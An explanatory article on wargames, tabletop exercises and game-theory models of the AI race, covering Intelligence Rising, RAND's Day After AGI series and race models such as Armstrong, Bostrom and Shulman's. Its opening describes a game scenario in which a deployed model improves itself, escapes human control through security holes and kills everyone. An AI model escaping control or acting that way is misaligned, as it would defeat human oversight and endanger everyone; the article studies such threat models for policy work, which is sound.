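# Wargames and simulation games about the AI race

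## What these games are and where they come from

In wargames and simulation games about the AI race, people play governments, AI companies and sometimes AI systems, and work through how a contest to build advanced AI might go. Researchers, think tanks and forecasting groups have run them since 2017, often with about a dozen people in a room for an afternoon. Armies have used wargames to train officers for two centuries, and the AI exercises draw heavily on Cold War games about diplomatic and nuclear crises.

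### A session in Paris

TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* opens with a typical AI wargame, a session of Intelligence Rising in Paris. The twelve players were former government officials, academics and AI researchers, split into teams that each represented one of the powers in the AI race. The game typically has four teams, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI*, representing governments such as China and the United States and companies such as OpenAI or DeepSeek. An hour in, when the game had reached 2026, the US team cut off all chip exports to China. Ross Gruetzemacher, the Wichita State University professor running the session, told the players that they had just raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, where the world's most advanced chip factories are.

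These games are played in turns. In each turn, every team decides what to do, someone works out the consequences, and the next turn starts from the changed world. In that exchange, Gruetzemacher was the facilitator, the person who runs the session (TIME's word is "moderator"). When he told the players that an invasion had become more likely, he was adjudicating, which is the wargamer's term for deciding the results of the players' actions. An adjudicator can use fixed rules, dice, expert judgement or a mixture of these.

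Later that afternoon, research breakthroughs brought human-level AI within reach by 2027 on the game's technology tree, the designers' chart of which capabilities must come before others. No team spent anything on safety research that turn. Gruetzemacher warned the teams that a catastrophe was now a matter of time and that their best chance was to cooperate, but they kept racing. In 2027, one team deployed a powerful model without being sure that it was safe. The model improved itself, escaped human control through security holes it had found, and killed everyone with novel nanotechnology.

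The players chose the embargo, the neglect of safety and the reckless deployment that led to that ending, but the designers and the facilitator decided what an unsafe model would then do. As TIME points out, the designers of Intelligence Rising think that very powerful AI is a few years off and highly likely to be dangerous, and they have written that view into the rules. Gruetzemacher hopes that players leave with "a more visceral sense of how fast things can go catastrophically wrong", but he does not offer the result as a forecast.

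### The race and its finish line

In an AI race, rivals each try to reach some advanced form of AI before the others, and each sets its pace partly by what it thinks the others are doing. Both Paris teams expected whoever got there first to gain enormous power and wealth, and neither trusted the other, so neither slowed down.

The United States and China race as states, while OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek and other firms race against both foreign and domestic rivals. The two contests affect each other. In January 2025 DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released a model comparable to some of OpenAI's best at what it claimed was a far lower cost. TIME reported that OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, then wrote to the White House that the American lead was narrowing and that the president should slash regulation. In a game whose only players are two governments, nobody can play a firm that uses the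 rivalry between states to argue for less regulation.

Competitors in the AI race can also talk to each other. The American and Chinese leaders discussed AI when they met in Beijing in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks, according to the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank (CNAS, 2026).

The goal of the race is harder to define. It is usually said to be artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks, but definitions differ, which matters when someone has to rule on whether a team has reached it. TIME defines AGI as a system that does almost any task better, cheaper and faster than a person. *On the Geopolitics of AGI*, written for the research institute RAND by Mitre and Predd, requires only human-level or superhuman cognition across a wide variety of tasks. A system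 that only equalled a competent programmer or accountant might meet RAND's definition but would not meet TIME's. The paper adds that the threshold may be unknowable. One RAND exercise uses this problem as its scenario. An American company claims to have crossed the threshold, and the players have to decide how to respond to a claim they cannot easily check.

The finish line in Intelligence Rising is radically transformative AI rather than AGI. CSER's *Intelligence Rising*, the game's page at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, defines this as AI that could bring practically irreversible change. The change must be broad enough to reach most important aspects of life, and extreme enough either to radically alter the measures by which people judge human progress and well-being or to reverse social trends that had looked permanent. The usual comparison is with the agricultural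 and industrial revolutions. One could in principle test for AGI in a laboratory, because the term describes what a machine can do, but a facilitator who declares radically transformative AI also needs a view on how technology spreads, because that term describes what happens to the world.

### Formats, and what they are not

A wargame is an exercise in which people make decisions in assigned roles, opponents or events respond, and the consequences shape the next decision. It doesn't have to involve a war. A tabletop exercise is a discussion, usually lasting hours, in which players talk through their decisions and a facilitator tells them what happens as a result. Emergency planners use the term for something simpler. In EA Forum's *Tabletop exercises*, members of an emergency team meet informally to discuss who would do what. A tabletop exercise is also a wargame if the consequences of the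 players' decisions shape later ones.

AI researchers have made particular use of two narrower formats. In a race game, rival teams develop AI over several turns that represent several years, as in Paris. In a crisis exercise, one group spends a short session advising on a single emergency that the designers have written in advance. The players may disagree bitterly, but they are all on the same side, and the adversary is only described in the briefing papers. A roadmapping exercise is a noncompetitive workshop in which participants map paths from the present to possible outcomes and mark the decisions where the paths branch.

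The label an organiser gives a game doesn't reliably show what type of game it is. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit forecasting group, calls its role-play a tabletop exercise, but it is a race game because it has rival roles and many turns.

The same group is better known for *AI 2027*, a written scenario on nearly the same subject, which Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025. In a written scenario, one set of authors decides what everybody does, so nobody objects if China's behavior happens to suit the plot. In a game, the person playing China may do something that doesn't fit the plot.

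In a computer simulation, the actors respond to one another by rules that a programmer wrote beforehand. Its advantage over a game played by people, such as former government officials, is that the programmer can run it ten thousand times and count the outcomes.

Game theory causes more confusion, because it also uses the terms "game" and "player." RAND has published a mathematical model of the AGI race in which each side makes one choice, whether to accelerate. Each side weighs the advantage of being first against the risks it sees: an AGI that nobody controls, new weapons in the hands of non-experts, and a great-power crisis that escalates. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) analyzes several such models to find which actions each player would most likely take, given the payoffs. Nobody plays a game in either study. The analyst lists the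 options, assigns a value to each combination, and works out what a player with those values would do. This makes the logic easy to inspect, but players can only choose options the analyst has listed, so a chip embargo can't happen in the model unless the analyst includes it.

### Two centuries of practice

In 1824 Georg von Reisswitz, a Prussian lieutenant, published the rules of *Kriegsspiel*, in which officers on two sides gave written orders over a map while an umpire worked out movement and losses with dice and tables. The Prussian army adopted it for training. The tables were slow and tiresome to use, and in 1876 General Julius von Verdy du Vernois proposed dropping most of them and letting an experienced umpire decide. Wargamers have argued ever since about whether to rely on written rules, which treat every player alike and leave a record that others can check, or on an umpire, who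 can handle orders that no rule-writer foresaw.

Researchers at RAND, then working largely for the US Air Force, extended the method from battles to foreign policy. In the political games that Herbert Goldhamer, Hans Speier and their colleagues ran in 1955 and 1956, players acted for governments and referees judged whether the real government could plausibly make each move. The referees also played "nature", deciding events outside any government's control, such as the death of a leader. The economist Thomas Schelling adopted this kind of game for officials who might face such a crisis themselves. In September 1961 he ran games about Berlin at Camp David. The teams sat in separate rooms and sent their moves to a control group, which told them what had happened.

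RAND's "Day After" method dates from the early 1990s, when Roger Molander and colleagues used it for nuclear proliferation and then for attacks on computer networks. Players face a crisis set some years in the future, then face it again after it has worsened. The method differs from a drill in its last step, when players return to the present and must say what the government should do now to be better prepared for the crisis.

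AI became a subject of these games in July 2017, when Shahar Avin, a researcher at CSER, played out an AI future in a three-person role-play with Cotton-Barratt and Page at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. The role-play "did not end well", according to the CSER page. Avin then started designing his own game.

### The main AI exercises

Avin's game became Intelligence Rising. From 2018 it was a free-form role-play in which players could attempt anything, in public or in secret, and an expert facilitator narrated the results. Each turn covered two simulated years, and play usually continued until radically transformative AI arrived. Avin and collaborators from Cambridge, Oxford and Wichita State then wrote rules for the actors' powers and resources, the possible research and how to resolve actions, so that sessions would vary less and facilitators would need less expertise. Verdy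 du Vernois had done the opposite by removing rules. A standard exercise has four to twelve players, takes about four hours and often covers ten to fourteen simulated years, or five to seven turns. A charity, Technology Strategy Roleplay, has managed the game since 2022. Players have included AI doctoral students and staff of leading AI laboratories.

The AI Futures Project's exercise covers a shorter period in more detail. It starts in January 2028, when a leading American company has just built an AI that works like a remote employee and codes as well as its best engineers, and it proceeds month by month, according to the Montréal community for AI safety, ethics, and governance's *AI 2027 Tabletop Exercise*. The roles include the US government, the company's leadership and its safety team, China, and the press and public. The fuller list in allai.events' *AI 2027 Tabletop Exercise* also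 includes the AIs themselves, so a player has to work out what the AIs would want, whereas in the Paris session the facilitator told the players what the runaway model did. The project has run the exercise for more than 200 people, including experts and policymakers, according to a resource page from SHRM, an American association for human-resources staff.

RAND's Day After AGI series consists of crisis exercises that grew out of an initiative on the geopolitics of AGI, launched in December 2023. Players act as the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the US president, and have two hours to recommend a response to a shock in frontier AI. Rich Girven, describing the series for RAND, counted 52 runs of nine scenarios in a year and more than 1,400 player hours, or thirteen to fourteen people a session. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* has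 since put the number of runs in the "hundreds". *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on a scenario explicitly about the race, in which China announces a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within twelve months just as an American company claims to have it already.

Others have used the same method. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with fifteen to twenty senior officials playing a cabinet. RAND Europe developed the exercises with the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, a research institute in Quebec.

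At least one government has also simulated the AI race in private. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's National Security Adviser, told TIME that in 2022 he started a planning process in the White House Situation Room for the possible arrival of AGI. Officials from Defense, State, Energy, Commerce and other bodies tried to anticipate American and Chinese actions, "playing them against each other to see how the race might unfold". The details are classified, and Sullivan would not say how the exercises ended.

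### Why people play

Analysts of bank runs or coups can collect a few hundred past cases and look for patterns, but there are no past cases of AGI. Mitre and Predd accept that AGI may never arrive, but argue that a government that assumes it won't will have no ideas ready if it does. Peter Huang, who took part in a simulated AI crisis that appears in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown*, believes this lack of preparation already exists. "There is nothing in place—no plan, no manual," he said.

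Lack of precedent would also justify writing scenarios, which are cheaper than games. The case for games is that the outcome of a race depends on several actors who react to one another. The effect of an embargo, for example, depends on how China responds, and that depends on what China thinks the embargo was for. Wargamers still repeat Schelling's argument that a person, however rigorous, cannot list the things that would never occur to him, but an opponent can think of a few of them.

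Games also produce evidence that is hard to get otherwise. According to an essay in War on the Rocks, a defence-policy outlet, wargames are arguably more realistic than surveys because players face the consequences of their decisions, and how and why players decide matters as much as what they choose. For example, an official who would tell an interviewer that safety comes first may spend nothing on it in a game when a rival is one turn ahead.

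Whether a game yields usable evidence depends a good deal on what its makers wanted from it. The purposes of Intelligence Rising listed on CSER's page include making radically transformative AI feel more plausible to policy staff and studying how those staff think about it. These aims conflict, because if the designers have tuned the rules to make danger feel close, the rules cause some of the players' alarm, and an observer will struggle to separate that from what the players already thought. The essay in War on the Rocks reserves the term "analytic wargame" for a much stricter kind of game, built like an experiment, with controlled variables and enough runs to test a specific hypothesis. The Paris session may have been very useful to its twelve players, but a single afternoon of play is not enough to estimate how often a chip embargo would end the way it did there.

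## Choosing the question and the format

The format of an exercise depends on its question, so it helps to write the question down before inviting anyone. According to War on the Rocks' *Getting the Most out of Your Wargame*, broad, open questions tend to produce areas for later analysis, while more focused ones tend to produce specific hypotheses. Neither kind produces a forecast. The Hoover Institution, which is building an open archive of wargames, also stresses this point.

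### Four purposes

In her 2020 dissertation at RAND's graduate school, *Building Better Games for National Security Policy Analysis*, Elizabeth Bartels sorted policy games into four types by purpose: system exploration, alternative conditions, innovation and evaluation. She was writing about national security in general, but the types also apply to games about the AI race.

In a system exploration game, experts pool what they each know about a problem, which gives the organisers a better description of it. Such a game could answer the question "How might Chinese companies get round an American chip embargo?" A player who has worked on export licences may well suggest a route that the designers missed. The game could not establish how many months the embargo would delay China, because the players would only be guessing.

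An alternative conditions game puts players in the same situation at least twice, with one feature changed, and compares what they do. It could show whether teams spend less on safety when they can see their rival's progress, but not how much spending would be enough to prevent a catastrophe, since the rules or the facilitator decide that. The changed feature also has to be the one the question is about. RAND ran its Robot Insurgency crisis exercise, which opens with a massive cyberattack of uncertain origin, four times with the same scenario and different participants. Comparing those runs gives some idea of how much the advice depends on who gives it, but not of how it would change if the government knew who the attacker was.

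Innovation games are for finding options that nobody has thought of yet. A good question for one is "What could Washington and Beijing let each other inspect, so that both could verify a pause in AI development?" One clever proposal from one player would make the game worthwhile. The game can't show whether Beijing would accept the proposal, especially if nobody present has worked for the Chinese government.

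In an evaluation game, players judge an existing proposal against criteria that the organisers set beforehand. For example, if officials had drafted rules for an emergency hotline between AI companies and the two governments, players told to exploit every gap could show where the rules fail. This would not show that a hotline is the best available measure, because the players would not have tested any alternatives.

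Bartels's scheme covers games for analysis. Lawfare lists teaching, exploration and analysis as main uses of wargames, and a session meant to give officials a sense of the danger belongs under teaching. Aims can conflict here, as they do in Intelligence Rising. An innovation game needs players who feel free to leave the script, but comparing conditions fairly requires giving every group the same one.

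### Roadmapping

Some questions can be explored without an opponent, such as which decisions lead towards or away from a dangerous race. A full roadmapping exercise has five steps.

1. Fix the end states. Each has to be concrete enough for two participants to agree on whether it has arrived. "AI goes well" fails this test. "The leading American and Chinese companies both open their largest training runs to outside inspectors" passes it.
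2. Work backwards from each end state, asking what must have been true just before. Inspectors need access to data centres and a way of checking what the chips are doing. Somebody has to invent that method, and somebody has to pay for the work, perhaps this year.
3. Mark the branching decisions, the points at which a different choice leads to a different end state. A research breakthrough is an event, so it goes on the map but is not a branching decision.
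4. Assign each decision to an actor who could really make it. Nobody can carry out "the world agrees to slow down".
5. Test each path by walking forward along it and asking at every branch whether the actor would want to go that way. If a path requires a company to give up its lead for nothing, the group has to add an incentive or drop the path.

*Avoiding the Precipice* (Afanasjeva, Feyereisl and colleagues, 2017) reports on an early workshop of this kind, which the AI Roadmap Institute held on 29 May 2017. Six people, most of them from GoodAI, the Prague company that founded the institute, asked how to keep research on general AI from turning into a race in which developers neglect safety to deploy sooner.

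Their report contains two example roadmaps. One covers the years before AGI as a single line of development, read from top to bottom, with actors, actions and risk factors grouped around each state of affairs. The other, which GoodAI had drawn before the workshop, begins just after a hypothetical company, C1, builds the first AGI. Its nodes are states of the world, and its links are decisions by C1, a government, a rogue actor or someone else. Traffic-light colours show how good or bad the outcomes are.

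The C1 map handles the third and fourth steps well, because every link has an actor and a decision. Both maps work forwards from a given situation to what could follow, so they tend to turn up futures that follow easily from that situation and miss things that a good outcome would need but nobody is yet providing. GoodAI's *Roadmapping the AI race to help ensure safe development of AGI* (2018) gives the method a wider purpose that includes picturing a desired future and finding the best path to it.

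A map for the next few years looks very different from one for the next century, and the group did not want to commit to either. They considered assigning probabilities to dates, such as a 25 per cent chance that AGI arrives within 15 years and a 75 per cent chance that it arrives in 15 to 400 years. They also noticed that the actors' own forecasts affect the race. If developers announce AGI too early and too often, people stop believing them and may then underestimate the risk that a rogue actor deploys an unsafe system.

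Afanasjeva and colleagues worked through the dilemmas of different actors and often arrived at cooperation as a way to ease the race. They proposed starting where the stakes are low, for instance with joint training of talent, and setting up a kind of safety helpline that developers could use without revealing who they were or what they were building. These proposals are better read as a list of ideas than as evidence of how racing companies would behave, which is weak because all six participants had come to prevent a race and none had the job of winning one. Rosa, Afanasjeva and Millership described a follow-up workshop whose primary objective was to find a solution and whose secondary objective was to understand the race. In Bartels's terms, GoodAI had moved from system exploration to innovation.

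### Testing a policy with a story

A roadmap describes each state of the world with only a box and a few words. Two later projects gave more detail about the world around each decision.

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, built a set of scenarios between August 2024 and April 2025. Its team listed 25 parameters that could change major decisions about AI policy, investment or research, then kept nine that were as causally independent of each other as possible. It dropped an attack on Taiwan's chip supply because that would matter mainly through its effects on other parameters, and job losses because they mostly result from other parameters. The team turned the nine into yes-or-no questions with explicit thresholds. Automated AI research counts as a "yes" if AI agents can speed up the whole research process at least threefold. An international safety agreement counts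 only if it binds at least twenty countries or regions, including the United States, the EU and China.

Nine yes-or-no questions allow 512 combinations of answers. CFG went through pairs and triplets of answers, threw out those it judged inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, and sorted the remaining combinations into roughly ten types of future. This method, called morphological analysis, lets readers see which futures were excluded and why. One rule removes 128 of the 512 combinations by excluding every world in which the American and Chinese governments race without automated AI research. CFG reasoned that AI would probably not become a national security priority without the gains from that automation. Another rule excludes worlds with powerful, freely downloadable models and no large-scale misuse, which CFG considered less useful to policymakers but did not think unlikely. The share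 of remaining scenarios in which open models lead to misuse therefore reflects CFG's choices and doesn't show how likely misuse is.

Turner and Kokotajlo (2025), in *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, start from a policy instead of a set of futures. Both belong to the AI Futures Project, whose *AI 2027* was a forecast in story form. In scenario scrutiny, a policy's supporter tries to write a plausible story in which the policy makes the world better, and keeps asking what happens next. If nobody can write such a story, that is a reason to doubt the policy.

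Some proposals fail as soon as someone tries to write a scenario about them. A person who calls for "democratic, multinational development of AGI" may be unable to say what happens after the agreement is signed. Other proposals hold up until the story reaches a hard decision. Many people share the goal "Beat China", but a writer has to decide what the United States does with a one-year lead. Turner and Kokotajlo also test a law that makes AI developers liable for harm. In their story, an American company is two months ahead of a Chinese rival and unsure whether its best system is safe. It can continue and risk losing control, or stop and lose the lead, and the threat of a lawsuit does little to help with either problem. They accept that liability might do more good in a world where the main danger is criminal misuse.

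The method also changed their own plans. They wanted their next scenario to include a pause agreed between the United States and China, but saw that the two countries would need verification technology that did not exist. So they added a crash programme for verification earlier in the story. Working backwards in a roadmapping exercise is meant to reveal missing steps like this.

Turner and Kokotajlo acknowledge that passing the test proves little. They compare it to requiring a blueprint from a construction firm: the client can use the blueprint to reject hopeless bids, but having one isn't enough to win the contract. An author who wants the policy to succeed can still write a story in which China tolerates it. Turner and Kokotajlo guard against this by asking whether the world in the story is in equilibrium, meaning that every actor has already done what best serves its interests, given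 what the others have done.

### What a race model does instead

Modellers also use mathematical race models to find a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player can gain by changing its own choice alone.

The best-known model of this kind is in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Each of n teams has a capability c, a random number between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI works with probability equal to the winning team's s, and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, another team's success at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, where e stands for enmity. With e = 0 a team doesn't care which team succeeds, and with e = 1 it considers a rival's success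 as bad as a disaster.

The maximum capability, μ, determines how much skill matters relative to recklessness. Dropping all precautions adds 1 to a team's score, which is a small advantage if capabilities range up to 10 but an overwhelming one if they range only up to 0.1.

Suppose two teams are complete enemies (n = 2, e = 1), μ is 1, and neither team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If both choose full safety, each wins half the time and the AI always works, so each has an expected payoff of 0.5. If one team lowers its safety to 0.8 while the other stays at 1, it wins 68 per cent of the time and its payoff rises to 0.68 × 0.8, or 0.54. The other team has the same incentive, so safety falls on both sides until it reaches 0.5. A team that then went down to 0.4 would win about 60 per cent of the time, but its AI would work only 40 per cent of the time, so its payoff would fall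 from 0.25 to 0.24. At 0.5, each team has the same chance of winning as under full safety but half the payoff, and the risk of disaster is 50 per cent.

The general formula comes from weighing the benefit to a team of a small cut in safety, ε, against the added risk. The cut raises the team's chance of winning by ε/μ, and each extra win is worth s × e to the team. But in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway, the cut raises its AI's chance of failure by ε. The two effects balance when se/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(en). If μ is at least en, the teams choose full safety.

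Knowledge changes the result. If each team knows only its own capability, weaker teams take bigger risks to make up for their weakness; in the example, a team chooses a safety level of half its capability. If every team knows everyone's capability, the best team always wins, but it can afford only as much safety as its lead allows. Its safety level is its lead over the second team divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. Two random numbers between 0 and 1 are on average a third apart, so two complete enemies run a risk of two thirds. The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these risks of disaster, all with μ = 1:

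| What each team knows | Two teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 0% | 80% |
| Only its own | 67% | 56% | 83% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 42% | 83% |

Less enmity always lowers the risk, and more teams usually raise it. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal. In that case only weak teams gamble, and a weak team is less likely to win when it has more rivals.

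Surprisingly, the teams are safest when they know least. Afanasjeva and colleagues cite this model when they warn that some forms of cooperation that seem sensible may make AI development less safe. If two laboratories share their progress reports as a friendly gesture, they may discover that they are almost level. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge, however, that secrecy makes it harder to build trust and so to reach agreement.

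The model gives a reason to expect that more information makes the race more dangerous, but its percentages don't estimate the real risk, because nobody has measured e for Washington and Beijing or μ for AI research. An alternative conditions game can then check whether people behave as the model predicts when they can see a rival's progress.

### When RAND's models allow cooperation

Armstrong and colleagues assume that everyone is racing. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, criticise the earlier model for leaving out the incentives behind the decision to race. Theirs is the RAND model in which each country makes a single choice, either to accelerate or to keep a baseline pace that puts more weight on reducing risk. One of the two countries is certain to build AGI, and the first to do so gets A while the other gets B.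 If only one accelerates, the slower country still has a chance x, less than half, of coming first. If either accelerates, both payoffs fall by c because of the added danger.

A country that accelerates alone gains an expected (0.5 − x)(A − B), before subtracting c. If A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.25, the gain is 0.25 × 8, or 2. If c is 1, each country does better by accelerating, whatever the other does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because both accelerate and get 5 each when they would have got 6 each at the baseline pace. If c is 3, a country that accelerates alone ends up worse off, so mutual restraint is stable.

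Even when c is 3, mutual restraint is not certain, because each country still does better to accelerate if it expects the other to. This result depends on the assumption that one accelerating country already exposes both to the full danger, so the second adds nothing to it by joining in. If the second country added more than 2 to the danger, it would do better to hold back. Abraham and colleagues list this assumption among those that later work could change.

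They also let the race run over many rounds, with a probability p in each round that AGI does not arrive. Until it does, ordinary AI progress pays each country something: C if both keep to the baseline pace, F to a country that accelerates alone. If each country has to pick one pace and stick to it, restraint is stable when

((1 − p)/p) × ((0.5 − x)(A − B) − c) < C − F.

With the numbers above and c at 1, the second bracket is 1. If AGI has a one-in-ten chance of arriving each round, the per-round payoff from the baseline pace has to be only about 0.11 higher than from accelerating alone. If the chance is one in two, it has to be 1 higher. Restraint is therefore easier while AGI seems far away. If the countries can also change pace in response to each other, the threat of retaliation can sustain an agreement, but only if each can detect that the other has sped up.

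Root, also at RAND, is more pessimistic. In the simplest version of Root's model, the United States and China would grow fastest by cooperating, but the dominant equilibrium is for each to sabotage the other. Root then adds "wonder weapons" that an AGI breakthrough might bring, repeated play, and the option of a pre-emptive strike, and each addition makes the rivalry worse. Conditions that could support cooperation, through a nonproliferation agreement, appear only when the model includes accumulating existential and systemic risks from misuse, misalignment or proliferation.

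The two RAND papers disagree about repetition, which can help cooperation in one and harms it in the other. Players have different options in the two models, so a reader quoting either result should first check what those options were. The papers agree on the main condition for cooperation, which is that the shared danger must be large enough to outweigh the prize. Abraham and colleagues also assume that both governments see the danger alike. A game can be useful where that assumption is in doubt, because its players can look at the same evidence and disagree about how serious the danger is.

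### The formats compared

CNA, a research organisation that works for the US Navy, developed *Wargame Pathologies* (2019) from conversations with the Naval War College. The conversations began with the misuse of wargames and expanded to every way a professional military wargame can fail. People can misuse even a sound exercise, often weeks later, by quoting its result for a purpose that the format cannot serve.

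| Format | Time needed | What it yields | Typical misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roadmapping exercise | One day for the Prague workshop, plus preparation and writing up | A map of decisions, who makes them and where they lead | Treating the branches on the map as the only ones possible |
| Scenario set | About eight months at CFG | Contrasting futures in which to try out a policy | Counting scenarios as if they were odds |
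| Scenario scrutiny | As long as the writing takes; no session | Gaps and contradictions in a policy | Presenting one favourable story as proof that the policy works |
| Mathematical race model | Desk work; no players | Conditions under which certain incentives lead to racing or restraint | Quoting a risk that rests on invented inputs as an estimate |
| Race game | About four hours for Intelligence Rising | Rival teams' moves over several simulated years, and their reasons | Reporting the ending as a forecast |
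| Crisis exercise | About two hours for RAND's series | Advice on one emergency, and the disagreements behind it | Reporting one group's advice as what a government would do |

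## Building the rules of a race

The designers of a race game have to decide who plays, what a team can do in a turn, how fast the technology advances and what counts as winning. Each decision makes some endings more likely than others. This is easiest to see in Intelligence Rising because it is the best-documented AI race game.

### From free play to rules

In the early free-form version described in *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2019), players chose their own roles. The facilitator decided outcomes using his own understanding of how the world works, and sometimes a random number generator. The designers asked players to be realistic but not timid, so about one action in ten was supposed to be something the player thought only 10 per cent likely in reality. They ran more than 30 events, with between 3 and 70 participants each. The scenarios covered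 topics as varied as talent poaching and religion, and the designers struggled to find patterns in them.

So they settled on a fixed cast and research system. The new version had eight roles in four organisations: the presidents and defence chiefs of China and the United States, and the chief executives and heads of AI research at Tencent and at Alphabet, Google's parent company. Each organisation assigned a limited number of "talent" points to research projects and rolled one die per point. A single number called "world chaos" represented all kinds of global instability, including the possibility that excitement about AI would distract governments from inequality or climate change.

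The number of research projects open to each team grew as AI capabilities multiplied, and some players felt overwhelmed. They chose at random, took the first project that looked good enough, or fixed on one distant technology. Avin and colleagues partly blamed the game's mechanics, but thought that real laboratories might face the same difficulty if AI speeds up AI research. The game alone can't show how much of the confusion came from the rules.

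### What a team can do

Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues ran the later version 43 times between September 2020 and July 2024, and describe it in *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (2025). The game's four teams are the American and Chinese governments, an American company such as Alphabet or Microsoft, and a Chinese company such as Tencent or Baidu. Larger groups can add another company, according to Axios.

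In each turn a team chooses two policy actions and allocates its AI talent. A policy action can be anything the players can describe, from a visa scheme to a naval blockade. With only two actions, a team has to choose which issues to address, so a government that uses both on Taiwan can't act on disinformation that turn. Teams commit to their choices without knowing what the others have chosen, and the facilitator then resolves all the choices at once. A team can keep an action or a research project secret, and the facilitator then resolves it privately. The designers' slides for players, *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, require at least one of the two actions to be public.

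Every team has four scores. Hard power is military strength. Soft power covers persuasion, legislation and the ability to attract talent. Teams use cyber power for hacking and defence, and they can spend the fourth score, budget, to buy more of the other three. The facilitator rolls several six-sided dice for an action, and each 5 or 6 counts as a success.

The designers reduced the technology tree to two lanes, each with rising levels. One lane covers AI that handles language and models the world. The other covers reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and its levels involve increasingly complex environments. At the fourth level, basic research can lead to either of two systems that count as radically transformative in the game. One is AGI, which here means a single agent that pursues goals. The other is comprehensive AI services (CAIS), a large collection of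 specialised systems that together could do the same work.

Lower down the tree, each advance is a card with a reward. General Language Model, a first-level technology, adds one point of talent. It leads to a product, Prompt Continuation, which adds one point of budget, and to a capability, Automated Propaganda, which adds one point of soft power.

New applications also bring "concerns", predefined harmful side effects that players can reduce. Global stability starts at 7 out of 10 and falls when concerns go unaddressed or when the United States and China commit hostile acts against each other. Every two turns, or four simulated years, the facilitator rolls dice for an American election, accounting for factors such as unrest over unemployment, foreign interference and the state of the economy.

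A team wins if one of its four scores stays three points above the next highest for a full turn, or if it safely develops AGI or CAIS. Everyone loses if global stability reaches 0 or if a team develops one of these systems without sufficient safety measures. A final dice roll determines whether a finished system is safe. Facilitators judged the degree of safety somewhat differently, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that this makes their games less comparable.

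Some mechanics applied only when the players' actions required them. If the teams signed a treaty, for example, the facilitator could secretly ask each team whether it was complying or trying to defect. The more effort the teams had put into verification, the harder it was to defect.

In 2023 the designers added a "policy tree", which draws on research into governing advanced AI. They also built a separate mechanic for computing power at a participant's request. Until then, a single talent score had covered each team's researchers, data and chips, even though chips became highly contentious in most games.

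### One turn with numbers

The following example plays the second turn of a game. The designers supplied the cards, the two policy actions, the starting stability of 7 and the rule that a die succeeds on a 5 or 6. They also supplied the rule of one die per point of talent, which dates from the first version. The other numbers, the throws and the facilitator's rulings are illustrative. One success is enough unless otherwise noted in the table, so two dice succeed 56 per cent of the time and three dice 70 per cent.

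Suppose that Alphabet published its General Language Model in the first turn, so that every team can now build on it, and that stability is still at 7.

| Team | Policy actions | Research | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Public: more visas for AI researchers (2 dice). Public: a labelling rule for AI-written text (3 dice) | 2 talent on a safety technology | The visas bring 1 talent. The labelling rule and the safety research fail |
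| China | Public: an offer of talks about AI (no roll). Secret: a hack of Alphabet (3 dice, 2 successes needed) | 2 talent on Automated Propaganda | The hack succeeds. The propaganda system works and adds 1 soft power |
| Alphabet | Public: a research hub abroad (2 dice). Public: a campaign about its safety record (2 dice) | 3 talent, in secret, on the second language level; 2 talent on Prompt Continuation | The hub fails. The campaign adds 1 soft power. Alphabet reaches the second level, and its product adds 1 budget |
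| Tencent | Public: university scholarships (2 dice). Public: lobbying Beijing for chips (2 dice) | 3 talent on the second language level | The scholarships bring 1 talent. The lobbying and the research fail |

China was lucky, because three dice give two successes only 26 per cent of the time. But the facilitator still has to decide what the hackers found, because everything in a turn happens at once. If the hack came before Alphabet's breakthrough, China copied nothing new, but if it came after, China now has the second level too. Here the facilitator decides that it came after. Alphabet doesn't know that it has lost its lead, and the American government doesn't know that Alphabet was ever ahead. The facilitator made the ruling in a few seconds, without involving any player. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that when a theft like this succeeds in the final turn, it can change the whole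 race immediately.

China's propaganda system then raises a concern about disinformation. The American labelling rule would have reduced it, but the rule failed, so stability drops to 6.

The second turn ends with an American election. The facilitator would normally let the president's party keep the White House on a roll of 3 or more, but requires a 4 or more because of the propaganda, which cuts the party's chances from 67 to 50 per cent. The roll is a 3, so the party loses. The American players start the third turn as a new administration and must decide whether it still wants the talks that China offered the old one.

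According to the slides for players, a game has four to six turns of about half an hour each. In the example, the facilitator had to settle eight policy actions and five research projects in one turn, and some of the results were secret. Ross Gruetzemacher told Axios that the team had spent a lot of time trying to shorten the game "and it just doesn't work", although an abbreviated version takes about three hours.

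### How rules produce findings

More than one team often develops radically transformative AI on the last turn. Each of these teams rolls separately for safety, and if any system is unsafe, the story ends badly. Suppose each system has an 80 per cent chance of being safe. With one team, the chance of a good ending is 80 per cent. With two it is 0.8 × 0.8, or 64 per cent, and with three it is 51 per cent. For three teams to have an 80 per cent chance of a good ending, each system would need a 93 per cent chance of being safe.

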